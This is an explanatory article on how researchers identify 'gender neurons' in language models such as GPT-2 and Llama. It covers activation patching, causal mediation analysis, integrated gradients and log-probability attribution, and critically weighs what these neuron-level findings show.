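# Gender neurons in language models: how neurons shared across tasks are found, and whether they are interpretable

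## What a gender neuron is

A gender neuron is a single small unit inside a language model, often one of several hundred thousand, that researchers have picked out because it matters for predicting gendered words such as "she" or "he", "woman" or "man", and "Mary" or "John". Language models write text by predicting one word after another. After "The nurse said that", a likely next word is "she", and after "The sister is nice, isn't", it is "she" again. Only the second prediction follows from the meaning of the noun, because a sister is female by definition, while a nurse can be anyone. Researchers call the unit a gender neuron because of how they picked it, and it is harder to determine whether it has anything to do with gender as such.

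### Factual and stereotypical gender

The nurse prompt is the running example in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which studies gender bias mainly in GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. After "The nurse said that", "she" has a probability of 22.4% and "he" has 3.1%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises "he" to 31.5% and lowers "she" to 2.4%.

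The more recent sister prompt comes from *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026), which introduces a benchmark, a fixed collection of test prompts, to separate factual from stereotypical gender. Gender is factual when it is part of a word's meaning, as in "sister" or "king", and stereotypical when it rests on social expectation, as in "nurse" or "pilot". Linguists call these lexical and social gender, and social gender varies by period and culture. Sorting words into these groups takes judgment. Following earlier work, Veloso and Schütze treat first names as factual, though they concede that a guess from a name can be wrong. Their word lists classify "maidservant" as factual, but "maid", "feminine" and "masculine" as stereotypical.

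The two kinds of gender differ in strength, especially for "she". In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, the average probability of the expected pronoun after a factually gendered noun, such as "sister" or "brother", is about 0.55 for "she" and 0.66 for "he". After a stereotypically gendered noun, such as "nurse" or "pilot", it is 0.15 for "she" and 0.55 for "he". Olmo 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the same pattern, with 0.09 for "she" and 0.36 for "he" after stereotypically gendered nouns. Part of the difference between the pronouns may come from a general lean towards "he", but the averages cannot separate this from a stronger stereotype about pilots than about nurses.

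Most of this research concerns English and a choice between two genders. English has no grammatical gender, so a short list of pronouns and nouns covers most of what there is to test. In Spanish or German every noun has a gender, and a neuron that affects the choice of article might have more to do with grammar than with people. Veloso and Schütze leave open whether their findings apply to such languages. They use only two genders because most earlier work does and because the models they tested rarely predict gender-neutral pronouns, but they add that this choice helps to erase non-binary people from the literature. Vig and colleagues used existing datasets with only two genders, and tried to compensate with extra experiments that treat "they" and "person" as neutral. Using two genders is also convenient, because comparing two candidate words reduces the model's behaviour to one ratio. *Neuron-Level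 Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) is an exception, with separate searches for feminine, masculine and gender-neutral neurons.

### From a neuron to a word

GPT-2, Llama and Olmo are all transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B). Each layer in a stack then adds its result to every token's vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. A later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

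Layers come in two types, and they alternate. Attention layers carry information from one word position to another, which is how the noun "nurse" can affect the prediction two words later. Feed-forward layers work on each position by itself, and this is where the neurons are. Without a constant term that many models lack anyway, the output of a feed-forward layer is

FF(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

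Here x is the rescaled residual stream at that position. Each neuron i has an activation aᵢ, a number that depends on x, and an output vector vᵢ, which is fixed after training. The input therefore changes only how much of vᵢ the neuron adds. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total.

This way of writing the layer owes much to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. In their account, each neuron is a small memory whose input vector is a key, which matches some pattern in the text, and whose output vector is a value, which makes certain next words more likely. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 text beginnings that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, such as passages about the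 military that end in "base" or "bases". They found 3.6 per key on average, an early sign that one neuron can have more than one meaning. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) still write the layer in this form in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that researchers train to split a model's internal vectors into more readable parts.

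After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for every token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. For a choice between two words the arithmetic is short. Softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels, and what remains is

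log( p(she) / p(he) ) = (e_she − e_he) · r

where r is the final vector and e_she and e_he are the rows for the two words. In the GPT-2 example this number is about +2.0 after "The nurse said that" and −2.6 after "The man said that". Since r is a sum, each neuron at the last position has a direct share in the result: its activation times (e_she − e_he) · v, apart from one more rescaling step before the unembedding. The same multiplication, applied to the whole vocabulary, gives the vocabulary projection that researchers use to guess what a neuron is for. A neuron also has indirect effects, because later layers compute their own contributions from a residual stream that it has already altered.

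A single neuron usually contributes only a small share of a layer's output. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the word ranked highest by the layer's summed output was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron. A layer can therefore predict "she" even when none of its neurons ranks "she" first.

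The meaning of "neuron" varies between papers. Vig and colleagues use it for one coordinate of the vector that a layer produces. Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, use it for feed-forward neurons and comparable units inside attention heads, and they call a neuron's activation a coefficient.

### Why one neuron can push both ways

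In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, an activation could not fall below zero. It was max(0, k · x), where k is the neuron's input vector, so the neuron either added its output vector or did nothing. Newer models mostly use gated layers. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several versions, found that they improved prediction, and put their success down to "divine benevolence" for want of an explanation. A gated neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector g and a linear input vector k, and its activation is a product:

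a = Swish(g · x) × (k · x)

Swish(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)). It is close to z when z is large and positive, and slightly below zero when z is negative. Llama and Olmo use this version, called SwiGLU.

The consequence, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain, is that strong activations can have either sign. Suppose g · x is 3. Swish makes that about 2.9. If k · x is 2, the activation is 5.7, and if k · x is −2, it is −5.7. The gate settles whether the neuron is active at all, and the linear input settles whether the model adds the output vector or subtracts it. A neuron whose output vector favours "she" over "he" will favour "he" over "she" whenever its activation is negative. (A mildly negative gate value reverses the sign again, though the activation is then small: with g · x at −1 and k · x at 2, it is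 −0.5.)

The output vector alone doesn't determine whether a gated neuron is feminine or masculine. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both the linear input vector and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. Whether the stored vector points towards "she" or "he" is therefore an arbitrary result of training.

Yu and Ananiadou report such sign changes in Llama-7B for the prompts "The nurse is a" and "The guard is a". One neuron in layer 20, whose output vector raises "herself" and "mother" and lowers "himself" and "son", has an activation of 1.09 in the nurse sentence and −0.03 in the guard sentence. They interpret the opposite signs as one mechanism that serves both genders. But −0.03 is close to zero, so the neuron favours "woman" in the nurse sentence and has almost no effect in the guard sentence. Their two other feed-forward examples are also uneven,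 with activations of 0.15 and −0.04 for one and −0.06 and 0.18 for the other. Only the attention unit on their list is close to symmetrical, at −0.41 and 0.38.

A neuron's positive and negative activations can respond to unrelated things. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that large positive and large negative activations are about equally common in gated layers. Inputs that point roughly along k + g produce the positive ones, and inputs that point roughly along k − g produce the negative ones. These two directions are nearly at right angles, so the two kinds of input have little in common, and Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count every neuron as two features, one per sign. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe a neuron with strong positive activations on the English pronoun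 "it" and strong negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns, both feminine and masculine, which someone looking only at the positive activations would miss.

### Three claims in one label

Calling a neuron a gender neuron can mean that it responds to gendered words, changes gendered predictions, or represents gender, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

It is easiest to show that a neuron responds to gender. Researchers run the model on sentences about women and sentences about men, and look for neurons whose activations differ. This is how You and colleagues select their neurons. But a difference in activation is a correlation, and Vig and colleagues warn that a model's internal vectors can contain information that the model never uses. A neuron might activate strongly on "sister", but later layers might cancel its output vector, or that vector might have no bearing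 on the next word.

To show that a neuron changes predictions, researchers have to set its activation to another value, leave everything else alone, and see whether the odds of "she" against "he" change. You et al. do this after selecting their neurons. A neuron can have such an effect without responding to gender. For example, a neuron might have the same activation in every sentence and an output vector that slightly favours "she". Removing it would shift the odds in every prompt, though its activation carries no information about whom the sentence is about. Another neuron might raise the probability of all pronouns, so removing it would make both "she" and "he" less likely. Yu and Ananiadou found neurons in the early layers of Llama-7B that contribute to gendered predictions and that the model also needs for arithmetic. They called these general neurons to distinguish them from gender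 neurons.

Representing gender is a stricter requirement than the other two combined. The neuron's activation should track gender across many kinds of input (nouns, names, pronouns), its sign should mean the same thing in all of them, and it should affect little besides gendered words. A given neuron is unlikely to meet this standard. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, hold that most neurons encode several entangled concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. Shabalin and Piotrowski report results more favourable to neurons. They had a language model sort text excerpts by which of two neurons they activated. When the excerpts came from the top of each neuron's activation range, neurons did about as well as the learned features that researchers often use in their place. The neurons' scores dropped noticeably when the excerpts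 came from the whole range. A neuron can therefore look purely gendered in its ten strongest examples but also respond to other things at the moderate activations found in ordinary sentences.

One way to test whether neurons represent gender is to change the prompt and see whether the same neurons still matter. Veloso and Schütze sort their prompts into gender tasks. Each task has an assumption, the part of the prompt that signals gender, and a prediction, the gendered word that should come next. In "The sister is nice, isn't", the assumption is a factually gendered noun and the prediction is a pronoun. "The nurse is nice, isn't" has the same prediction, but its assumption is stereotypical. In "Mary identifies as", the assumption is a name and the prediction is "female". A shared neuron is one that ranks among the most important for two or more tasks.

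The number of neurons counted as shared depends on the ranking cutoff, since lists of the top 100 for each task will overlap more than lists of the top ten. Two tasks that both end in a pronoun will also share any neurons that help produce pronouns, whether or not those neurons distinguish "she" from "he". An importance score does not indicate whether a neuron's activation was positive or negative, so a neuron could rank high for nouns because of its positive activations and for names because of its negative ones.

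## Finding gender neurons by swapping activations

One way to test whether a neuron changes gendered predictions is to give it the value it has in a different sentence, a technique now usually called activation patching. Causal work on single gender neurons started with Vig and colleagues, who used this technique on GPT-2 in 2020. Researchers had already forced individual neurons on or off, for instance in translation models, but Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues credit the 2020 study with making causal methods more popular in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024).

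### Total, direct and indirect effects

The method comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use in settings such as drug trials. A drug can act on a disease directly, but it can also give patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for them may affect the disease too. The analysis separates the part of the drug's effect that passes through the aspirin, called the mediator, from the rest. This requires assumptions with patients, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the drug. The analysis is much simpler with a language model, because researchers can run the same sentence again with any change they like.

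In language models, the change of noun corresponds to the drug and a neuron corresponds to the aspirin. For a profession with a female stereotype, the new noun is "man" and the outcome is the ratio y = p(he) / p(she), with the anti-stereotypical pronoun in the numerator. For a profession with a male stereotype, such as "doctor", the new noun is "woman" and the ratio is inverted.

Let y(s, z) be the ratio when the model reads the sentence with noun s, while the neuron under test has the value it takes in the sentence with noun z. The three effects are then

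total effect = y(man, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

natural direct effect = y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

natural indirect effect = y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

and Vig and colleagues average each of them over all their sentences.

Measuring the total effect requires no intervention inside the model. After "The nurse said that", y is 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14. After "The man said that", it is 31.5/2.4, or about 13.1. The total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6 (93.8 if the two ratios aren't rounded first). Changing one noun raises the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" more than 90-fold.

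To get the indirect effect of one neuron, the researchers first run "The man said that" and record the neuron's value at "man". They then run "The nurse said that", replace the neuron's value at "nurse" with the recorded one, and let the later layers compute as usual. If y rises from 0.14 to 0.15, the indirect effect is 0.15/0.14 − 1, or about 0.07, a tiny part of the total effect of 92.6. The direct effect comes from the reverse experiment, in which the model reads "man" but the neuron keeps its "nurse" value. For a single neuron, the direct effect will usually be close to the total effect, because nearly everything else in the model has changed.

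### Results in GPT-2

The prompts combine 17 templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 sentences. The templates include "The … laughed because" and "The … was promoted because", and Veloso and Schütze's benchmark still uses several of them. The total effect averages 112.3 in GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the effect comes from training. It is also larger for professions that people rate as more strongly gendered, though the correlation is moderate (0.35 to 0.45 across model sizes, using the logarithm of the effect).

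The results behind these averages vary widely between templates. When the noun is "woman", "she" is 2.5 times as likely as "he" in one template and 45 times as likely in another.

Swapping about 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small is enough to match the effect of swapping all of them, and 57% of these neurons are in layers 0 and 1. Layer 0 is the word embedding, the stored vector for each token before any later layer adds to it. Swapping most of the remaining neurons as well adds little, and many of them reduce the effect. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies activation replacement to whole layers of models that process both images and text, cites the 4% figure as a sign that gender bias in GPT-2 is sparse.

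However, 4% of the neurons is a larger set than it sounds. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates at each word position in each of its 12 layers and the embedding. The study counts each coordinate as a neuron, which makes 9,984 in total, so 4% is about 400. Swapping all 768 coordinates of layer 0 turns the vector for "nurse" into the vector for "man", and the model then computes exactly what it would for "The man said that". Swapping these 768 neurons, under 8% of the total, is therefore guaranteed to produce the full effect whatever the model has learned about gender, and the set found by the search is about half as large.

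Vig and colleagues always swap activations at the profession word, which also favours the early layers. By the middle of the network, attention layers may already have copied information from "nurse" to "said" and "that", and a swap at "nurse" comes too late to change those copies. Even so, the effect rises a little again in the middle layers, after falling steeply from layer 1.

A "neuron" in these results is a coordinate of the layer's representation, not a feed-forward neuron. A feed-forward neuron generally adds something to all 768 coordinates, so each coordinate is a sum of small contributions from the embedding and from every earlier feed-forward neuron and attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer). The same coordinate also carries over from one layer to the next. In the smallest GPT-2, Vig and colleagues saw vertical stripes in their plots where a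 coordinate had a similar effect in several consecutive layers. A high score for one coordinate in layer 5 doesn't identify a feed-forward neuron responsible for it, and we can't infer from the 4% or the concentration in early layers what to expect of feed-forward neurons.

The choice of nouns is a further complication. "Nurse" has stereotypical gender and "man" has factual gender, so the swap mixes the two. A neuron that is neutral on "nurse" but strongly masculine on "man" would get a high score, because moving its value into the nurse sentence would make "he" more likely, even though the neuron had no part in the model's preference for "she" after "nurse". The nouns also differ in that only "nurse" is a profession. This contrast has nonetheless become a standard test. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which proposes a new way of finding circuits, still sets a stereotyped occupation against "man"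 or "woman" in its gender task, and describes the contrast as isolating what the occupation contributes.

### Small effects that multiply

Swapping all neurons together has a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of swapping each neuron alone. The joint effect is 112.3 against a sum of 4.0 in GPT-2 small, and 225.2 against 2.9 in GPT-2 XL, the largest version. Swapping every neuron is the same as changing the noun, so the joint effect equals the total effect by definition. The sum would equal it too if the neurons' effects simply added up. Vig and colleagues call this difference synergism and conclude that the neurons compound one another's effects.

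A gap of this size can arise even if no neuron alters what another one does, because the effects are ratios and ratios multiply. Suppose 1,000 neurons each raise y by 0.5%, regardless of the others. Their separate effects add up to 5, but together they multiply y by 1.005 to the power of 1,000, or about 147, so the joint effect is about 146. In GPT-2 small, most of the gap disappears on a logarithmic scale, since the natural logarithm of 1 + 112.3 is 4.7, not far from the sum of 4.0. This comparison is rough, because the averages run over sentences with very different effects and the sum counts the same information once for every layer it passes through. Still, we cannot conclude from the two numbers alone that the neurons interact.

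The same caution applies to the contrast with attention heads. The sum of the heads' individual effects differs from their joint effect by at most 11.3%, from which Vig and colleagues infer that heads work mostly independently. The head experiments used different prompts, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and measured which continuation the model preferred. The total effect in these experiments is only 0.25 in GPT-2 small, and at that size multiplying the individual effects gives nearly the same answer as adding them.

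The gap, whatever its cause, is a problem for anyone who ranks neurons one at a time. A sum of 4.0 over 9,984 neurons is an average effect of 0.0004 per neuron, or a 0.04% change in y. Below the top few hundred neurons, the ranking may depend on very small differences. Each neuron's effect is also measured while every other neuron keeps its "nurse" value, and that effect could be larger or smaller once some of the others have changed.

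Swapping one neuron at a time can also miss redundant neurons. If either of two neurons is enough to keep "she" ahead, swapping only one has no effect, and both get a score near zero. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that tests of single components will systematically miss such causes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) demonstrates the problem in a toy transformer built so that either of two attention heads suffices. The paper's search algorithm removes components step by step, so it discarded the first head and kept the second, whereas a search that tests each head separately would have found neither.

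Testing every combination of neurons is impractical because n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations. For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used a greedy search, which adds the most useful head to the set at each step and then tests the rest again. The first 10 heads it selected matched the effect of all 144 together. This search took too much computation for neurons, so they ranked the neurons by their individual effects and added them in batches of 96. The 4% figure therefore depends on that ranking, and a better search might find a smaller set.

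De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, searched for a whole set of neurons at once. They trained a mask that selects which neurons to change, with a penalty for each one selected, and learned the replacement values at the same time. Their model was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word, with 1,300 hidden units. On the same profession data, changing an average of 5.7 units (about 0.4%) at the profession word reversed the pronoun in 95.8% of cases. But this is easier than matching the whole effect of a new noun, since the other pronoun only has to become the more likely of the two. The learned values may also be ones the model would never compute for a real word. De Cao and colleagues suspect that the model stores gender in other units, and that the few they found only set those units at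 the start.

### "They" and models other than GPT-2

Vig and colleagues repeated the experiment with "person" as the new noun and "they" as the pronoun. The total effects are much smaller, between 7.5 and 12.5 in the four GPT-2 versions they report. In GPT-2 medium, the indirect effects are also low and spread fairly evenly over the layers, with no peak in the first layers. They conclude that the model has not learned a distinct, sparse representation of gender-neutral reference.

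I would be natural to read this as the absence of "they" neurons, but the prompts make it hard to tell.

After "The accountant said that", "they" can refer to the accountant or to a group of other people, and its probability includes both uses. That probability is also low for every profession. In the smallest GPT-2, it ranges from 0.2% to 4.2% after "The … said that", compared with 1.1% to 31.8% for "he", so there is less variation for any neuron to explain.

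The concentration in the first two layers is specific to GPT-2. Vig and colleagues tested five other models: Transformer-XL and XLNet, which also predict words in sequence, and BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in blanked-out words. In most of them the effect declines gradually towards zero across the layers, with some fluctuation, and in Transformer-XL it rises steadily over the first third of the layers. Vig and colleagues have no compelling explanation for the difference. Several of these models also have little effect to locate. The total effect on the profession prompts is only 3.7 in the smaller BERT and 0.7 in the smaller XLNet, compared with 36.2 in Transformer-XL and 29.6 in the smaller RoBERTa.

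### Later searches for gender components

Later studies have mostly applied the swap to larger units than single neurons. In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) looked for attention heads in GPT-2 small, using an extended set of profession prompts. They intervened at the last word of the prompt, where the model predicts the pronoun. They compared three methods: ranking heads by swapping them one at a time, an automated circuit search that tests the connections between components, and a learned mask like the one for the LSTM. Five heads ranked in the top ten under all three methods.

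Most of these heads are in the final layers, whereas Vig and colleagues found theirs in the middle. Chintam and colleagues attribute this difference to the different prompts used in the earlier attention experiments. They suggest that the late heads move gender information from the profession to the end of the sentence, which would fit with early layers mattering most at the profession word. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that later neuron studies found bias neurons mainly in the final layers, though in some models they are in both the first and last layers.

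Chintam and colleagues also retrained only the selected heads on gender-balanced text. When they retrained the heads chosen by the mask, the share of stereotyped choices fell from 0.58 to 0.55 on one bias test, but the improvement on another was marginal. They warn that components found with a fixed set of templates may not contribute to other forms of gender bias.

Mathwin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 small prompts containing a name, such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "he". *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how the information travels in three steps: the first layer processes the name, attention heads in layers 4 and 6 carry the result to the word "is", and heads in layers 9 and 10 carry it from there to the end of the prompt. Feed-forward layers matter more here than in a well-known task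 where the model has to repeat the right name. But the circuit search treats each feed-forward layer as a single unit at each position, so it cannot show which neurons are responsible.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weights into learned subcomponents instead of using the model's own units. It traces the prediction of "her" in "The princess lost her crown" to 150 of these subcomponents. The two largest contributions come from different pathways. The set is incomplete, because the probability of "her" falls from 0.586 to 0.443 when the remaining subcomponents are treated in the most unfavourable way.

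Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, swap learned directions in the residual stream, each of which can combine many coordinates. Their prompts state a person's pronoun, often mention someone else with a different one, and then return to the first person. A model might use the stated pronoun, repeat the most recent one, or choose the one that fits the stereotype of the person's occupation. The researchers found directions for all three behaviours in the six models where they trained directions. A mixture of the three behaviours, fitted using swaps of the whole residual stream, accounts for 91% to 99.5% of the models' choices. The directions for recency were distinct, but those for the stated pronoun and the stereotype overlapped so much that they behaved like a single subspace. If that holds more widely, a search for stereotypical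 gender will often find components that also handle gender stated in the text.

The main obstacle to swapping single neurons is the amount of computation required. Testing 9,984 neurons on 2,873 sentences takes almost 29 million runs of GPT-2 small. Llama 3.1 8B has 46 feed-forward neurons for each of those 9,984 coordinates, and each run uses a model nearly 70 times as large. Ranking all of them therefore requires methods that score many neurons at once, such as integrated gradients, which estimates each neuron's effect from the slope of the model's output.

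## Finding gender neurons by their contribution to the predicted word

The gradient of a word's probability with respect to a neuron's activation measures how much the probability would change if the activation changed slightly. A single backward pass, the calculation developers use to train networks, gives this gradient for every neuron. Multiplying each neuron's gradient by its activation gives an estimate of how much it contributes to the word's probability, without testing neurons one at a time.

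### Integrated gradients

The quick estimate fails when the output has levelled off. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues call this saturation in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020). *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives the example F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x rises from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 but stops rising at x = 1. The slope at x = 2 is zero, so the method estimates x's contribution as zero, even though x is the function's only variable. Probabilities level off in a similar way near 0 and 1.

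Sundararajan, Taly and Yan solved this problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) by adding up the slopes along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input. For images, the baseline could be a black picture. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied the method to feed-forward neurons, with an activation of zero as the baseline. Let a be the neuron's activation, P(t) the probability of the expected word if the activation were t instead, and P′(t) the slope at that point. The score is

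score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

and in practice a sum over m steps replaces the integral:

score ≈ (a/m) × [P′(a/m) + P′(2a/m) + … + P′(a)]

Dai and colleagues use 20 steps, and so do Veloso and Schütze.

Suppose the probability of "she" is P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2t − 2))) when the neuron's activation is t, and that its actual activation is 4. The probability is 0.998 at that activation and 0.12 with the neuron at zero, so the neuron adds about 0.88. The slope at 4 is only 0.005, and multiplying it by the activation gives 0.02. This is far too low because most of the rise happens around t = 1, where the slope is 0.5. The integral includes that part of the curve and equals the full increase of about 0.88, while the 20-step sum gives 0.86.

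The match is exact because integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means that the scores of all the variables add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline. If only one neuron changes, its score is the whole difference, which is how much the probability of the predicted word would fall if the neuron were set to zero.

This calculation would be slower, however, than setting each neuron to zero. The version of BERT that Dai and colleagues used has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so a single prompt would need 737,280 backward passes. They report 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, which would require half a million passes per second. They must therefore have scaled many neurons together, for instance a whole layer, and taken all the slopes from the same pass. Scaling one layer at a time takes 240 passes per prompt in BERT and 640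 in Llama 3.1 8B.

Scaling neurons together can give nonzero scores to redundant neurons, which single swaps miss, but a neuron's score then no longer predicts the effect of removing only that neuron. Suppose the output is a₁ + a₂, capped at 1, and both activations are 1. Setting either neuron to zero has no effect, so each would score zero if tested alone. When both rise from zero together, the output reaches the cap halfway along the path, and each neuron scores 0.5.

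Dai and colleagues looked for neurons behind facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. For each fact, they used several differently worded prompts and kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the prompt's highest score in most of them. They adjusted the required share of prompts, initially 70%, until facts had between two and five neurons on average, so the average of 4.13 is partly a product of the procedure. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for neurons chosen by the size of their activation.

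The comparison across prompts is meant to remove "false-positive" neurons related to grammar or word choice. But all prompts about Ireland's capital have the same answer, so a neuron that favours city names in general could remain on the list. Similarly, neurons that help produce pronouns in general will remain on the list for a pronoun task, however much the wording varies.

Dai and colleagues score neurons only at the blank, where the model predicts the answer. So they don't score a neuron's activity at the word "nurse", even if it strongly affects the predicted pronoun. This helps explain why most of the neurons they found are in the top layers, whereas Vig and colleagues, who swapped activations at the profession word, found the largest effects in the bottom layers of GPT-2.

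Veloso and Schütze use integrated gradients to rank neurons for each gender task by how much they contribute to the probability of the expected word, such as "she" after "The sister is nice, isn't". They use 6,294 prompts, half of them feminine and half masculine. Studies of factual recall usually drop prompts for which the model predicts a different word. Veloso and Schütze keep them, but they consider the neurons for some tasks less reliable because the expected word is so unlikely. In Llama, "she" has an average probability of 0.79 after a female name, but the expected name averages at most 0.0016 in any name-prediction task.

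Low probabilities also affect how much each prompt counts. When a probability is small, its slope is roughly proportional to it. A prompt where the expected word has a probability of 0.05 therefore counts about a hundred times as much in an average as a prompt where it has a probability of 0.0005. The ranking for a name-prediction task may depend mainly on a few prompts where the model assigns the name a relatively high probability.

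Gradient methods are practical for models with eight billion parameters and short prompts. Veloso and Schütze estimate that repeating all their analyses on both models takes about six hours on one graphics card. In 2025, Yu and Ananiadou called these methods impractical for large models and left them out of their comparison. The computation required does increase with the size of the model and the number of prompts. Gamboa, Feng and Lee, in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, say this is why they tested nothing larger than eight billion parameters.

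### The log-probability score

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoid gradients altogether. They take the residual stream h at the last position, just before the feed-forward layer adds its output, and multiply it by the unembedding matrix as if the model ended there. They then add one neuron's contribution, its activation a times its output vector v, and measure how much the log probability of the target word w rises:

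score = log p(w | h + av) − log p(w | h)

This requires one ordinary run of the model for each prompt, and then a short calculation for each neuron.

They include h because a neuron's effect on a word's probability depends on what the residual stream already contains and on how the neuron changes other words' scores. They illustrate this with a vocabulary of four words, whose scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 to these scores raises the first word's probability to 20%. One that adds 6, 4, 4 and 4 has the same effect, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A neuron can therefore add a lot to the score of "she" without making "she" more likely, if it adds as much to every other word's score.

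To test the score, Yu and Ananiadou set the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons to zero for each of 3,141 factual sentences in Llama-7B. The average probability of the right word fell from 21.5% to 9.2%, the largest fall among the eight scores they compared. Ranking neurons by how much they raise the probability, rather than the log probability, lowered it to 10.0%. Ranking them by the size of their activation raised it slightly, to 22.9%. All eight scores are static, meaning they use only values from one ordinary run of the model. Yu and Ananiadou mention the lack of a comparison with gradients and causal tests as a limitation.

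The choice between probability and log probability also affects which layers appear important. In Llama-7B, scoring neurons by the rise in probability selects those in the deepest layers, 23 to 31, while scoring them by the rise in log probability also selects neurons from layer 17 onwards. Yu and Ananiadou attribute the difference to how the two measures change as the vector at the last position moves from its starting value to its final one. The log probability of the right word rises steadily over the first two thirds of the way, but the probability stays low until the last third.

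A list of top neurons shows only those that make the predicted word more likely. For facts about languages, the positive scores of all feed-forward neurons in Llama-7B add up to 77.4, but the positive and negative scores together add up to 2.5. Neurons that make the correct word less likely must therefore contribute about −75. The top 100 neurons contribute 6.4, which is more than the overall total but only about 8% of the positive sum. If gendered predictions work similarly, the top neurons for "she" are a small share of those that make it more likely. The list also leaves out the neurons that make "she" less likely, whose combined effect is almost as large as that of all the neurons that make it more likely.

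### Value neurons and query neurons

The score treats each layer as if it were the last, so it misses a neuron's effect on later layers. Yu and Ananiadou therefore distinguish value neurons from query neurons. Value neurons directly raise the target word's probability and have high log probability scores. Query neurons help activate the value neurons, often from much earlier in the model, and their output vectors may be unrelated to the target word.

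Yu and Ananiadou find query neurons by their effect on attention neurons. An attention head multiplies the vector at an earlier position by a value matrix and then by an output matrix. They treat each row k of the value matrix, together with the matching column of the output matrix, as an attention neuron, with the row as its input vector and the column as its output vector. For a feed-forward neuron with output vector v, the inner product k · v indicates how much that neuron raises or lowers the attention neuron's activation. For each feed-forward neuron, they add up the inner products over the attention neurons with the highest log-probability scores. They call the feed-forward neurons with the largest sums query neurons.

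Setting 1,000 query neurons in the lower layers to zero lowered the probability of the right word by 95% in Llama-7B, compared with about 1% for random neurons. But query neurons are less consistent across sentences than value neurons. Yu and Ananiadou found that, on average, 14.1% of the value neurons in Llama-7B ranked in the top 300 for more than half the sentences about one kind of fact, compared with 5.2% of the query neurons. Most value neurons also have output vectors that favour words related to the answer, but few query neurons do.

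In their 2025 study of gender bias, Yu and Ananiadou used these scores to find the top 50 feed-forward value neurons, attention value neurons and feed-forward query neurons for "woman" after "The nurse is a" and for "man" after "The guard is a". The model ranks "woman" 15th in the nurse sentence and "man" 4th in the guard sentence. They then looked at the neurons that rank high in both sentences. These can include neurons whose activation changes sign between the sentences, but also neurons that have the same activation in both and raise the probability of both words, so the comparison selects general neurons as well as gender neurons.

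Most of the general neurons that Yu and Ananiadou describe are active at the marker that opens the text. This marker comes before "nurse" or "guard", so the model's computation there cannot depend on either word. The neurons have very large activations, and they rank high as query neurons because they have large inner products with the selected attention neurons. Averaging the scores over 1,000 sentences still left two of these neurons in the top ten, although setting just those two to zero reduces the model's accuracy on arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%.

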